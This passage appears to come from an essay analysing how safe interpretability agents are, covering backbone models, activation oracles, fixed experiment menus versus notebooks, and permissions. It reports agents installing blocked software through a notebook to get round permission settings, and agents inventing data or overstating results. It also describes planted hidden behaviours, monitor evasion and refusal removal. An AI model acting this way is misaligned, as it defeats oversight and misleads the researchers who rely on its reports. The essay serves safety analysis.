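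Drexler answers that restricting resources and information at a system's boundaries does constrain its capabilities, and that the scope of its competence can be fuzzy but still bounded. This seems right for a weak model that can call only a few simple functions, because the model is unlikely to find a flaw in them and people can check them thoroughly. The limits on ability and interface then reinforce each other. But Carlsmith argues that control over a system's options has to keep up with its capabilities. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran InterpAgent on three backbone models, one much weaker than the others. An interface restriction that was adequate for the weakest model would need testing again for the strongest, even if the scaffold hadn't changed.

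The claim that interpretability needs no dangerous ability is the most plausible of the three, at least for simple work. But Bengio and colleagues list programming, cybersecurity and AI research among the abilities that could lead to a loss of control, and an interpretability agent needs programming and a good part of AI research. What it learns about a model's internals may itself be hazardous. Still, the danger depends on how strong an agent's abilities are and which ones it combines. Carlsmith thinks that a system skilled at one kind of science, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. He also warns that specialised systems can be very dangerous if they specialise in something like designing viruses.

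The premise that the agent's job needs nothing dangerous therefore becomes harder to defend as we hand over more of the research and the agent becomes more useful for alignment. Testing the bow-tie neuron takes a few lines of Python and some knowledge of clothes. An agent that has to find out whether another model is deceiving its developers must anticipate how a model might deceive, and probably needs to be good at research in general.

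Developers also have reasons to avoid a backbone with only the necessary abilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that the most capable systems are generalists because models benefit so much from learning across many tasks and subjects. Narrow systems have beaten people, and sometimes more general AI, at chess and at predicting protein structures. But interpretability lacks the fixed board that makes chess suit a narrow system, because a feature in a language model could stand for almost anything people write about. A narrow backbone would probably be a worse investigator, and developers would be tempted to replace it.

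### Whether the ability has to be absent

A defender of interpretability agents could concede that an agent may have dangerous abilities and argue only that it has no way to use them. Drexler makes the best-developed case for this. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single mind with its own goals. The reference page *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that performs a particular task within limits on its output, resources and running time. Superhuman translation would count, even though it requires a very detailed understanding of the world. An agent that labels one neuron on a fixed budget and then stops would also count.

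Drexler argues that you can bound a system's task without bounding its knowledge of the world, and that a system with superhuman knowledge can still keep safely to its task. Bengio and colleagues' framework gives this some support. They claim that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to it) to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one of these would deal with most of the risk of losing control. If so, a strict enough interface could make a very knowledgeable agent acceptable. But they are cautious about relying on this. In their own design, an AI that only explains observations and estimates probabilities, they try to eliminate goal-directedness and also greatly reduce affordances, because agency comes in degrees and they want redundancy.

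Drexler was writing before most developers built their products on foundation models, large general models that they adapt to many uses. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years later, still accepts much of his account but criticises it for neglecting these models. Its author had understood Drexler, perhaps wrongly, to mean that people would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Many services would then have a capability restriction simply because of how they were trained. A service made of a general model and a prompt has no such restriction, and its safety depends on the prompt and the interface.

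This does not refute Drexler, who never assumed that his translator would be ignorant. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a follow-up that considers language models, keeps the central idea that general intelligence can be a property of a flexible system of services. But that idea also counts against safety by narrowness, because showing that each service is bounded does not show that the whole system is. Drexler says the services could include developing new services. He also acknowledges that such systems could help people build dangerous agents, and that how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging needs further study.

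The choice between these positions also affects what developers have to test. They can test an interface restriction without the model's cooperation by submitting forbidden requests to the scaffold and checking whether it runs them. To test whether an ability is absent, they have to set aside the agent's usual job and try hard to get the backbone to use that ability. Success shows that the ability is present, but failure may mean only that the test was poor. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that a system with problematic objectives would have reasons to manipulate the test. If the backbone is a general-purpose model, it is safer to assume that an ability is present until serious attempts to draw it out have failed.

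## General-purpose models behind a narrow task

Most published interpretability agents run on general-purpose models. Researchers write a prompt and supply tools but don't change the weights, so the agent's abilities are mostly those of a model that someone else trained for many other purposes.

### What the agents run on

Most agents since MAIA study language models, though *AnyBottle* (2026) reuses a shortened version of MAIA's prompts with vision-language models that run locally. HyVE and the agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* both explain the components of circuits that people have already located. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested HyVE on four backbone models in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built an agent that looks for planted behaviours.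 The agent in *PatternMiner* (2026) picks out the most influential attention heads in a small model and writes a mathematical rule for what the model does.

| Agent | Job | Backbone |
|---|---|---|
| MAIA | Label neurons in image models | GPT-4V |
| InterpAgent | Find and explain features | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* | Explain circuit components | Claude Opus 4.1 |
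| HyVE | Explain circuit components | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
| Investigator built by Sheshadri and colleagues | Find planted behaviours | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Agent in *PatternMiner* | Select attention heads and write a rule | GPT-6.1 Sol |

These models do quite different work under different prompts. In *AuditBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 is the investigator, and it also writes test scenarios for some of the tools and filters the output of an SAE. Claude Opus 4.1, which explains attention heads in the circuit-analysis agent, helped to build misbehaviour into some of *AuditBench*'s target models. It wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering a hidden behaviour in a model, with about ten facts about how the behaviour appears. A smaller Claude model expanded this into 40,000 documents, and training on them gave the target the behaviour.

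The circuit-analysis agent also shows that a backbone model can bring in knowledge that the agent's tools don't provide. One of its tasks was a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The agent could call four kinds of function and had no way to search for published work. But when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about this circuit, it listed the attention heads and what each one does without running any experiments. Somebody reading only the agent's logs could easily have missed this knowledge, because the agent had not mentioned recognising the task and most of its explanations did not use the published terminology.

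The backbone's system card, in which the developer reports its tests of the model, is the natural place to look for more dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1, the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk, but not CB-2, the higher one. That assessment covers the general model, not any interpretability agent. None of the agents in the table runs on Claude Opus 5.5, and an agent that could only measure activations would have few ways to act on what it knew about weapons. But if the model were used as MAIA's backbone, the card's findings about its abilities would still be the best starting point.

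### Activation oracles and other specialists

An alternative is to train a model for one interpretability job. MILAN, the one-shot procedure that MAIA outperformed, used a model trained specifically to describe neurons. In 2024 the research organisation Transluce fine-tuned a language model for a similar purpose. Others trained models to interpret SAE features, answer questions about a target's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), or describe what a target believes about its user. These models could handle new examples of the same kind, but nobody had tested them on much else.

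Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to make this kind of specialist more flexible. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary English as input, and answers the question. For example, if a target model has just read "He untied his bow tie", a researcher could record its activations at the last few words, give the oracle those activations but not the sentence, and ask whether the text is about clothing.

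To make this work, the researcher writes a prompt that contains the number of the layer the activations came from, one placeholder for each recorded activation, and the question. The oracle starts to process this prompt like any other. After its second layer, a program adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders:

*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ + ‖*h*ᵢ‖ · *v*ᵢ / ‖*v*ᵢ‖

Here *h*ᵢ is the oracle's activation at placeholder *i*, and *v*ᵢ is the activation from the target. The formula rescales *v*ᵢ to the same length as *h*ᵢ, so the oracle gets a signal of a consistent size wherever the activation came from. A researcher can therefore also give the oracle an SAE feature, or the difference between the activations of two versions of a model.

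A language model that hasn't been trained on this kind of input handles it poorly, so Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three types. In the first, the target has a system prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the target's tone or instructions. The second type turns seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after it. The third type needs no human labelling, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from ordinary text.

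The starting models were Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have roughly 8, 9 and 70 billion parameters, and Claude Haiku 3.5, whose size Anthropic does not publish. In the main experiments, each oracle read activations from its own starting model or from fine-tuned copies of it. Training took little compute. The Qwen oracle took 10 hours on one H100, a common AI processor, and the Llama oracle took 90 hours on the newer H200.

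One test measured whether the oracles could find knowledge that was not in the text. The researchers invented 100 people, each with a favourite food, sport, drink and so on, and fine-tuned the target models on their biographies. They gave the target only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for Maria's favourite food. With the open models, the untrained oracle was right about 5% of the time and the trained one about 14%. The Claude oracle was right 35% of the time, though adding more kinds of training data made no clear difference to its accuracy.

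This comparison shows what the specialist training added, because the general model in it is the oracle's own starting model. It doesn't show how the oracle would compare with a stronger general model that had other tools. The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so an oracle is of most interest when the target won't answer honestly. On tests with concealed information, the oracle matched or beat earlier white-box tools. But for spotting made-up facts, Karvonen and colleagues found in an informal experiment that simple prompting already worked well.

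It is also hard to tell how an oracle reached a correct answer, because it might have reconstructed the target's text from the activations and then read its own reconstruction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a model doing this could match a "true" oracle, which makes oracles hard to evaluate. The test with invented people avoids the simplest version of this problem, since the text contains only a name. But where reconstruction is possible, much of an oracle's apparent skill at interpretability could be ordinary reading comprehension, which it had before its special training.

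### Narrow in ability or narrow in habit

An activation oracle looks much narrower than a general model, but it contains one. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller matrices that training adjusts. Removing the adapter gives back *W* exactly. Anybody who has the oracle's weights in this form therefore also has the general model it came from.

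The answer is less certain with the adapter in place, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at things the new data don't cover. The Qwen oracle may well be worse at chemistry than plain Qwen. But none of the three training tasks is designed to remove knowledge of chemistry, and the oracle's scores on reading activations don't measure how much of it is left. Before calling the oracle narrow in ability, researchers would have to test its other abilities and check how easily a little further training restores them.

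*AuditBench* fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to have a hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained it not to confess when asked. The second round of training greatly reduced how often the models confessed, but they kept the behaviour. The analogy to an oracle that only talks about activations is imperfect, because the researchers wanted the behaviour to survive and included examples of it in the second round. Still, such an oracle could also retain things it has stopped talking about.

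A small specialist may still be much safer than a frontier model. An oracle built on an 8-billion-parameter model starts with that model's abilities, which are well below those of Claude Opus 5.5. But this protection comes from the weak starting model, which would offer it without fine-tuning. The oracle's interface can also be very strict, whether or not fine-tuning has made the model narrow, because an oracle answers one question at a time and needs no tools.

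Developers who want better oracles also have a reason to train them on more varied data. Karvonen and colleagues compared several training mixtures on twelve combinations of model and test, and the mixture with all three types of data gave the best result on ten. Part of this gain came from having more examples, so for one model they also fixed the number of examples at 400,000. Even then, adding the text-prediction task improved most of the scores, although it left fewer examples of answering questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* predicts that the largest further gains will come from improving this unsupervised part of the training.

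### What the specialist leaves to the general model

Even a very good oracle does only part of an interpretability agent's job. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered activation oracles to their investigator, a fixed program collected activations from 50 standard prompts and asked the oracle the same question five times about each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then read the answers, decided what to ask the target next, and turned the results into ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues divided the work similarly in one of their tests, where the oracle described how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations and a separate auditing agent formed the hypothesis.

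A general model, or a person, also has to judge whether the oracle is right. Oracles often guess wrongly, aren't trained to express uncertainty, and don't explain how they reached an answer. If an oracle reports that some activations are about formal dress, the general model or person might test this by changing "bow tie" to "necktie" in the text and seeing what happens to the activations. The oracle can read the new activations but doesn't design the comparison.

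The division between description and experiment matters because description alone seems to need much less capability. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) tested this with a system that detects anomalies in images. A language model interprets SAE features from the detector, and the system suppresses or amplifies some of them to improve its results. On ten categories of images, the unmodified detector scored 0.865. The score rose to 0.885 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the interpreter, 0.890 with Gemma 4 31B (a much smaller open model) and 0.879 with Qwen3.5-27B. The smaller models were good enough for this use. Despite the similar scores, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen agreed on only 69.5% of the feature labels, so at least some of the labels must have been wrong or too vague to compare.

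There is similar evidence from neuron labelling. *Beyond Top Activations* replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in one labelling method, partly because an earlier study had found the older Llama 2 about as good as GPT-4 Turbo at this job. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares a structured format for feature descriptions with ordinary English. Switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o barely changed how the two formats compared. That result is weaker evidence, because the difference between formats could be the same for both models even if one model wrote better descriptions.

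Small general models can sometimes run the experimental loop too, if the scaffold makes it simple enough. *LINE* reports state-of-the-art neuron labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which only has to propose concepts for an image generator and learn from the resulting activations. The version of MAIA in *AnyBottle* also has an easier job than the original. Its prompt includes ready-to-use tools and instructions to make only one to three pictures or edits per code block and to finish after 25 rounds. A fairly weak backbone may therefore be able to label a visual concept from start to finish.

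### The same agent on weaker and stronger backbones

For harder work, the most informative comparison is the one Khan and colleagues made with HyVE. They gave it 84 small transformers with known circuits, built from short programs for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. One transformer reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". HyVE is given the components that form the circuit, but not their roles. It must observe each component, propose a role, and test the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test refutes its first proposal, it may try two more. It then assigns each component to one of five categories, describes its role, and explains what the whole circuit is for.

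| Backbone | Category correct | Role description (0 to 1) | Task correct | Task correct with no validation | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both marked the role and task descriptions, and each answer got the lower of the two marks. This limits how much either model could favour its own work.

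Qwen, reputedly the smallest model and the only open one here, nearly matches the others on categories but falls far behind on descriptions. Categories are the easier test. Of the 163 components, 72 belong to the same category, so an agent that always chose it would score 0.44. Describing what a component does requires a much more specific hypothesis, and Qwen often went beyond its evidence by inventing details about particular neurons or positions. In a sample of 17 components, its hypothesis followed fully from its observations in only 41% of cases. Human raters scored how well the observations supported each hypothesis from 0 to 2, and Qwen averaged 1.41, against 1.94 for the other three models.

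For the column without validation, Khan and colleagues skipped the tests and kept the first hypothesis. Gemini's score fell by 14 percentage points and Claude's by 10, but Qwen's fell by only one, so Qwen had gained almost nothing from running experiments. The other models were also far ahead of Qwen even without tests, so much of their advantage must come from observing well and thinking of plausible explanations, which are fairly general abilities.

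None of the three stronger models was best at everything. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests. For example, a sound plan for the circuit that counts "x" was to swap a component's activations between positions with and without an "x", then check that the output changed as if the letters had changed. But nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, so many of its good plans produced no evidence. Claude's code almost always ran, but its plans were weaker. A model that is stronger in general may not be the better investigator.

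The scaffold also affects whether a capable backbone runs experiments at all. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, which ran on the same model as HyVE, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the circuit's purpose just as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the model under study in only 15 of them. In four cases, it worked out the answer from the examples without loading that model.

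The ranking changed again on a real language model. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. With Claude as the backbone, HyVE wrote eight role descriptions that human raters judged correct and two they judged partly correct. With GPT-5.4, six were correct and three partly correct. Gemini had written the best explanations for the small transformers, but here it got one right and seven wrong, because it often mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for one that produced it. Ten components are too few to rank the models reliably, but the results show that a good score on small, tidy circuits may not carry over. The researchers left out Qwen because it had done so badly on the easier test, so this comparison includes only large, general-purpose backbones.

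## Fixed experiment menus and open code execution

Most interpretability agents run on general-purpose models, so much of the restriction has to come from the interface. The most restrictive interface is an experiment API, a fixed list of functions that each run one kind of experiment. The least restrictive is open code execution, in which the agent writes and runs its own programs. An agent with both a fixed list of functions and a Python interpreter has open code execution, however it is documented.

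### Four functions and a program that runs them

The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, which explains the components of known circuits, has one of the tightest interfaces in use. It can call four functions. One splits a prompt into tokens and numbers them, so that the agent can refer to a position in the text. Another returns an attention pattern, which records how much an attention head draws on each token. A third runs activation patching between two prompts and reports how the probabilities of the next token change. The last is the logit lens, which translates an intermediate state *h* into the target model's vocabulary:

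*p* = softmax(*W*ᵤ LN(*h*))

LN is the model's final normalisation step, and *W*ᵤ is the matrix that normally turns its last state into a score for every token. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, so *p* is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that point.

In each round, the agent writes down its calls, and a separate program runs them and returns the results. The agent made 6,382 calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. None of the four functions opens a file, installs software or saves a change to the target.

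The agent writes each call as a line of Python, so how well such a menu restricts the agent depends on how the outside program handles that line. If the program checks the function's name against the list and passes on only the arguments, the agent can run only the listed functions. If the program instead hands the whole line to a Python interpreter, the agent could include other code and bypass the menu.

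Seer, an open-source library for running interpretability agents, supports both fixed experiment menus and open code execution. In its restricted mode, the target model runs on a remote machine and the agent can call only the functions that a researcher has exposed. Seer's tutorial *Scoped Sandbox usage* exposes two functions. One returns facts about the target's size, and the other takes text and returns the target's average last-layer activation for that text.

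This protects the target well but does much less to confine the agent. In the tutorial, the agent runs on the researcher's own computer and imports the two functions as a Python library. It can therefore run Python there and may be able to reach the researcher's files, though not the target's weights. Seer can also present the functions directly as tools, which the agent can use without Python.

### An API that guides without confining

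MAIA calls the functions listed in its API by writing a Python program, which an interpreter executes, so it isn't limited to those functions as it would be with a fixed menu. The query includes an instruction to write only one experiment function, but Python does not enforce this. MAIA's designers chose Python partly so that the agent could use existing packages as well as their own tools. The documentation also lists the loaded target model as something a program can refer to. A program meant to measure the bow-tie neuron could therefore change the network's weights, although nothing suggests that MAIA ever tried.

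*AnyBottle*, which reuses MAIA's design, tries to tighten it through a prompt that forbids the agent to import, create or overwrite the two objects that hold the experiment functions. The prompt then asks the agent to write its experiments as blocks of Python. The objects stay intact only if the backbone model obeys, so the rule is a task restriction, although it reads like an interface restriction. The prompt is a compact version for small models that run locally, and the rule is probably meant to stop them from breaking their own tools.

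*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes an agent, SAIA, that combines a menu with Python in the same way. SAIA has six predefined actions, such as generating an image or looking up the highest-scoring images, and composes them in scripts. These actions show what SAIA is likely to do, but they would limit it only if something outside the agent refused to run any other code.

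### Scribe and the live notebook

Scribe has no fixed menu of experiments. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes it as an agent the interpretability company built for its own research. Scribe works in a Jupyter notebook, a document where a user runs code one block at a time and sees each result beneath its block. Variables and loaded models stay in memory between blocks.

Goodfire's researchers say the biggest lesson they learned was to give agents direct access to a live notebook. Most coding agents write a script and run it from the start. If the script loads a large model and then fails because of a trivial mistake, the agent has to load the model again. In a notebook, it can correct one block and continue. Scripts also left the researchers with folders of nearly identical files. A notebook keeps the code, results and notes for one experiment together, which matters to Goodfire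 because human checking is the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run.

In one early test, the researchers gave Scribe a model trained on DNA, an SAE for that model and the genome of a common bacterium, and asked it to "find interesting SAE features". Scribe found a feature that was active on genes for ribosomal RNA, which cells use to make proteins. Goodfire and its collaborators had already reported the same feature in a preprint, so the finding was real but not new. In other tests, Scribe located the neurons that GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi, and steered an image generator with the difference between its activations on smiling and frowning faces. It also found a way to reduce unwanted memorisation in a vision model by pruning its weights.

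The notebook creates a security risk. Coding agents usually come with permission settings that block certain actions or ask the user first, but those settings do not cover code that the agent runs through a separate notebook. Goodfire warns that agents can therefore bypass them unless the user adds checks or isolates the machine. Its researchers have seen agents that were refused permission to install software they needed realise that they could install it through the notebook, although nobody had asked them to bypass a safeguard.

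Goodfire's researchers also found their agents biased towards optimism, and research has no equivalent of the tests a software agent can run to check whether its code works. An agent that could not obtain a dataset might invent data with the expected trend. Some agents presented poor results as a "meaningful signal", and others accepted perfect accuracy that came from a bug. The researchers had some success with critics, which are other models that review an experiment afterwards or interrupt it while it runs. In one example, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. The researchers also run several agents on the same question and treat agreement as replication. This is weaker than replication by independent people if the agents use the same underlying model, because they may make the same mistakes.

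Goodfire released a basic version of the notebook tool, and Seer builds on Scribe, according to Seer's page on the funding site Manifund. AutoInterp, an early community project that its developers say may be buggy, gives agents even more of the work. It takes a research question and returns a finished report, and general coding agents carry out most of the stages in between.

### Silico, as its maker describes it

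Goodfire now sells a research platform called Silico, which it says began as an internal tool. The product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises an agent that plans and runs experiments in a workspace for training and debugging models. Goodfire says it has also used such an environment for its own research and deployed it with customers.

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Thinking in Silico* that Silico costs $1,000 a month, which pays for five to ten autonomous experiments a week. He said that it adds four things to an ordinary coding agent: infrastructure for models with a trillion parameters, research judgement that Goodfire's staff have written into the prompts, a display that lets users trace results to their origins, and the ability to keep long experiments coherent. The underlying models come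 from Anthropic and OpenAI. These are a vendor's claims about a product it was launching, and Balsam's examples are successes.

The examples do show what customers want from such an agent. One user edited a model's weights to rescue a reinforcement learning run that had collapsed onto a single opening token. Another company is using Silico to automate post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product. At an internal event, Goodfire's staff removed half the parameters from some models and reported no loss of performance. These uses go well beyond examining a network. An interpretability agent seemed safer than other automated researchers largely because it did not train models, but an agent on Silico can train them.

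Goodfire adds its own safeguards, including activation monitors and a language model that acts as a judge. Balsam said the hard part is deciding when to apply them without obstructing legitimate science. He sees no harm in removing refusal behavior from an open model with about 8 billion parameters, but considers doing the same to a multi-trillion-parameter agent with access to a computing cluster a different class of risk. The two requests could be nearly identical, so safeguards must depend on the target model as well as the experiment.

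### What a fixed menu can bound

Suppose a menu has four functions, and each takes one argument with ten permitted settings, such as a layer number. The agent can make 4 × 10 = 40 different calls. A developer can run all 40 in advance and check that each does what it should. She can also store the 40 results for the agent to look up, so that it never accesses the target model.

The 40 possible calls can be combined into far more investigations than anyone could test. An investigation of 14 calls, about the average for the circuit-analysis agent, could take any of 40¹⁴ forms, or roughly 3 × 10²². Checking each of the 40 calls separately is enough if every call leaves everything as it was, because a call then has the same effect whatever came before it. But it is no longer enough if one call can save a file or change a weight that later calls depend on.

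If one of the functions has a field for a free-text prompt, the number of possible calls becomes very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of exactly 20 tokens, and without a length limit the number is unbounded. All four of the circuit-analysis agent's functions accept prompts the agent writes. In Seer's tutorial, the function that describes the target's size takes no argument, so there is only one possible call, while the function that reads activations accepts any text.

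An interpretability agent can hardly work without a field where it can write its own prompts. The circuit-analysis agent, for example, tested whether an attention head in GPT-2 was specific to sentences about giving by writing new sentences in which one person talked to another or a company sent a client a proposal. A list of approved prompts would have excluded these sentences unless someone had already thought to include them.

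Once developers can no longer list every possible call, they can still try to limit what the calls do, which depends on what receives the text. When the circuit-analysis agent sends a prompt to GPT-2, the function returns numbers and a few likely tokens, however strange the prompt is. An image generator might draw something objectionable. A capable language model that writes long answers can help with tasks the agent cannot do alone, so the menu gives the agent some of the target's abilities. If a Python interpreter receives the text, a single text field is enough for open code execution.

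Logging still works with free text, because every call consists of a function's name and its arguments. For example, the circuit-analysis agent is instructed, but not forced, to run patching experiments, and anyone with the log can search for patching calls to check whether it did. A reviewer can also repeat a call on the same target and compare the numbers. Repeating the whole investigation is less reliable, because the backbone may run different experiments the second time.

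A menu also makes it harder to pass off invented data as a measurement. The outside program produces every number, so a reviewer can compare the agent's report with the log. In a notebook, the agent's own code produces the numbers, and the reviewer has to read that code to know whether a result was measured on the target or made up. The reviewer may also need the exact software and variables that were in memory when the code ran. Seer helps with this because it can save and restore the state of the whole remote machine, but somebody still has to read the code.

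### Four permissions

Giving an agent access to a model's internals can mean three different permissions. A fourth permission, access to the outside world, often comes with them.

Reading activations means running the target on an input and recording the numbers inside it, which leaves the target unchanged. Changing activations, as patching and steering do, affects only that run. Writing weights alters the target itself, and the agent or anyone else can then save, copy or deploy the altered version. The fourth permission covers the network and credentials, such as passwords and keys for other systems.

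Changing a model's activations can have the same effect as changing its weights. Many layers add a fixed list of numbers, called a bias, to their output, and the bias is part of the weights. If *b* is the bias and *v* is a steering vector, adding *v* to the layer's output at every position has the same effect as replacing *b* with *b* + *v*. An agent that can only steer can therefore still make the target behave like a differently trained model, and the main safeguard is that the change ends with the run.

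Different interpretability tasks need different permissions:

| Task | Read activations | Change activations | Write weights | Reach the network or credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find what a classifier relies on from its scores | No | No | No | No |
| Label a neuron or feature | Yes | No | No | No |
| Test a circuit component by patching | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Correct a target's answers by steering | Yes | Yes | No | No |
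| Swap, prune or retrain components | Sometimes | No | Yes, on a copy | No |
| Question a model that runs on a company's servers | No | No | No | Yes |

The work in the first row requires the least access to the model. SAIA receives only a classifier's score for each image, yet Li and colleagues report that it found that the image model CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms. MAIA's documented functions read a neuron's activations and change only the input pictures, so labelling the bow-tie neuron requires only permission to read activations.

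*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that is told about a cough and a long flight and focuses on the cough. Its features for lung infection are strongly active, and its features for jet lag are inactive. The agent explains this and, if the user asks, steers the features so that the model answers similar questions better in future. This only works if somebody leaves the steering on, and the steering then lasts as long as a change to the weights would.

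Few tasks need to change a model's weights, and those that do can use a copy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tests whether two attention heads do the same job by swapping some of their weights and measuring how much the model's predictions change. The researchers ran these swaps themselves to score the agent's work, and the agent had no function for them. Scribe's pruning experiment and the repair of the collapsed training run on Silico also belong in this row.

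Experiments rarely need network access. A researcher can download the target and its software before the agent starts, as Seer does, and then close the connection. A target that runs only on its owner's servers does need a connection. In one of Seer's examples, Claude questions Kimi, a model from the company Moonshot, through an online service that requires a key. The notebook runs on the researcher's computer, in the same environment as the key. It would be safer to keep the key on another machine, behind a function that takes a question and returns Kimi's answer.

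Open code execution grants these permissions together. If a notebook has the target loaded in memory, code that can read a weight can also overwrite it, so an agent that only needs to read activations gets the first three permissions. To withhold one of them, a developer has to move the target to another process or machine and let the agent reach it only through functions. The developer can block network access separately, on the computer that runs the notebook, but needs to test the block. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that test environments they had believed to be closed were not.

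### What a tight menu costs

A menu contains only the experiments that somebody foresaw. When the circuit-analysis agent's researchers doubted the published description of one attention head, they measured its attention on 150 passages from a large collection of text. This takes a few lines of code, but the agent's menu has no function that draws passages from a collection or counts results. The agent could have written 150 passages itself and read the attention pattern for each, but they would have been a poor sample of ordinary text. The agent also had to group heads by function without being able to swap them, although its researchers judged the groups by swapping heads.

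It is harder to say how much a restricted agent loses overall. MAIA's labels got worse on average when its designers removed either the photographs or the generated pictures, so a missing tool can matter even for a simple job. When Li and colleagues built SAIA, they loosened MAIA's format by allowing free-form blocks of code and keeping variables from one experiment to the next. This suggests they found the stricter format a hindrance. But they also had SAIA test its own conclusions, so its results do not isolate the effect of the looser format.

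Goodfire's advice is firmer, but it compares notebooks with scripts, which both allow open code execution, so it offers little evidence about fixed menus. The company also gives no figures for the comparison. Seer's documentation also offers advice, recommending the notebook for exploration and the restricted mode for controlled experiments and benchmarks.

The closest thing to a measured comparison suggests the opposite. In Khan and colleagues' tests, Claude Code, which had no fixed sequence of steps, did no better than HyVE at identifying a circuit's purpose. However, HyVE also writes code, so Khan and colleagues fixed the order of the work but not the list of possible actions. A better test would run the same model on the same targets twice, once with a fixed menu of experiments and once with a notebook where it can run its own code. Seer's two modes would make this fairly easy to set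 up.

Developers can recover some of the lost flexibility by letting the agent propose new functions. To measure a head on 150 passages, for example, an agent could describe the function it needed, and a researcher could read the code once and add it to the menu for every later investigation. This suits work such as labelling, where an agent repeats the same few experiments on thousands of neurons and the menu soon stops growing. For a request as open-ended as the one Goodfire gave Scribe, nearly every experiment might need a new function, and the researcher would have to review each one.

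## Knowledge of model internals that can also do harm

Restrictions on an agent don't limit what people can do with its findings. Suppose an agent stays on task, can run only a few approved experiments, and has no dangerous skills. It studies a deployed language model and reports which features the developer's safety monitor relies on. The developer can use the report to repair the monitor, but someone else can use it to get past the monitor. Even a perfect task restriction wouldn't prevent this, because the agent did what it was asked to do. A stricter limit on experiments would help only by preventing the agent from finding out what it was assigned to study.

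### Locating, changing and improving

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, survey more than 200 papers and arrange them as a pipeline. Researchers locate the components behind a behaviour, intervene on them, and use what they learn to build a better model. All three kinds of result have protective and harmful uses:

| What the result shows | Protective use | Harmful use |
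|---|---|---|
| Where a behaviour is located | Monitor the features involved and stop the model when they become active | Write inputs that leave those features inactive, so that the monitor misses them |
| How to change the behaviour | Correct a false belief or remove private data | Insert misinformation or censor a subject |
| How to make a model smarter or cheaper to train | Make a medical model more reliable on a small budget | Build a more capable system before anyone has adequate safeguards for it |

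Safeguards are behaviours too, and published work has found that refusal in open-weight chat models can be located and weakened. Research on auditing models for hidden faults raises a similar problem. It needs models with planted faults, such as those in *AuditBench*, because otherwise nobody could check whether the investigator's answers are right. Researchers therefore have to know how to produce the faults they want to detect.

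This knowledge can do harm even when no person intends it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists as a risk that the field's tools could make models better at deception. Barez and colleagues describe one way this might happen. If developers deploy or publish their inspection methods, sufficiently capable models may learn to store information where those methods don't detect it, for example by spreading a computation over many components.

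### Whether an agent adds to the danger

People could do all of this before interpretability agents existed. The argument that agents make things worse depends on four claims: that people who would misuse the findings can get a model's weights, that ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't serve them just as well, that automation makes the work cheaper or opens it to less skilled people, and that defenders gain less than attackers.

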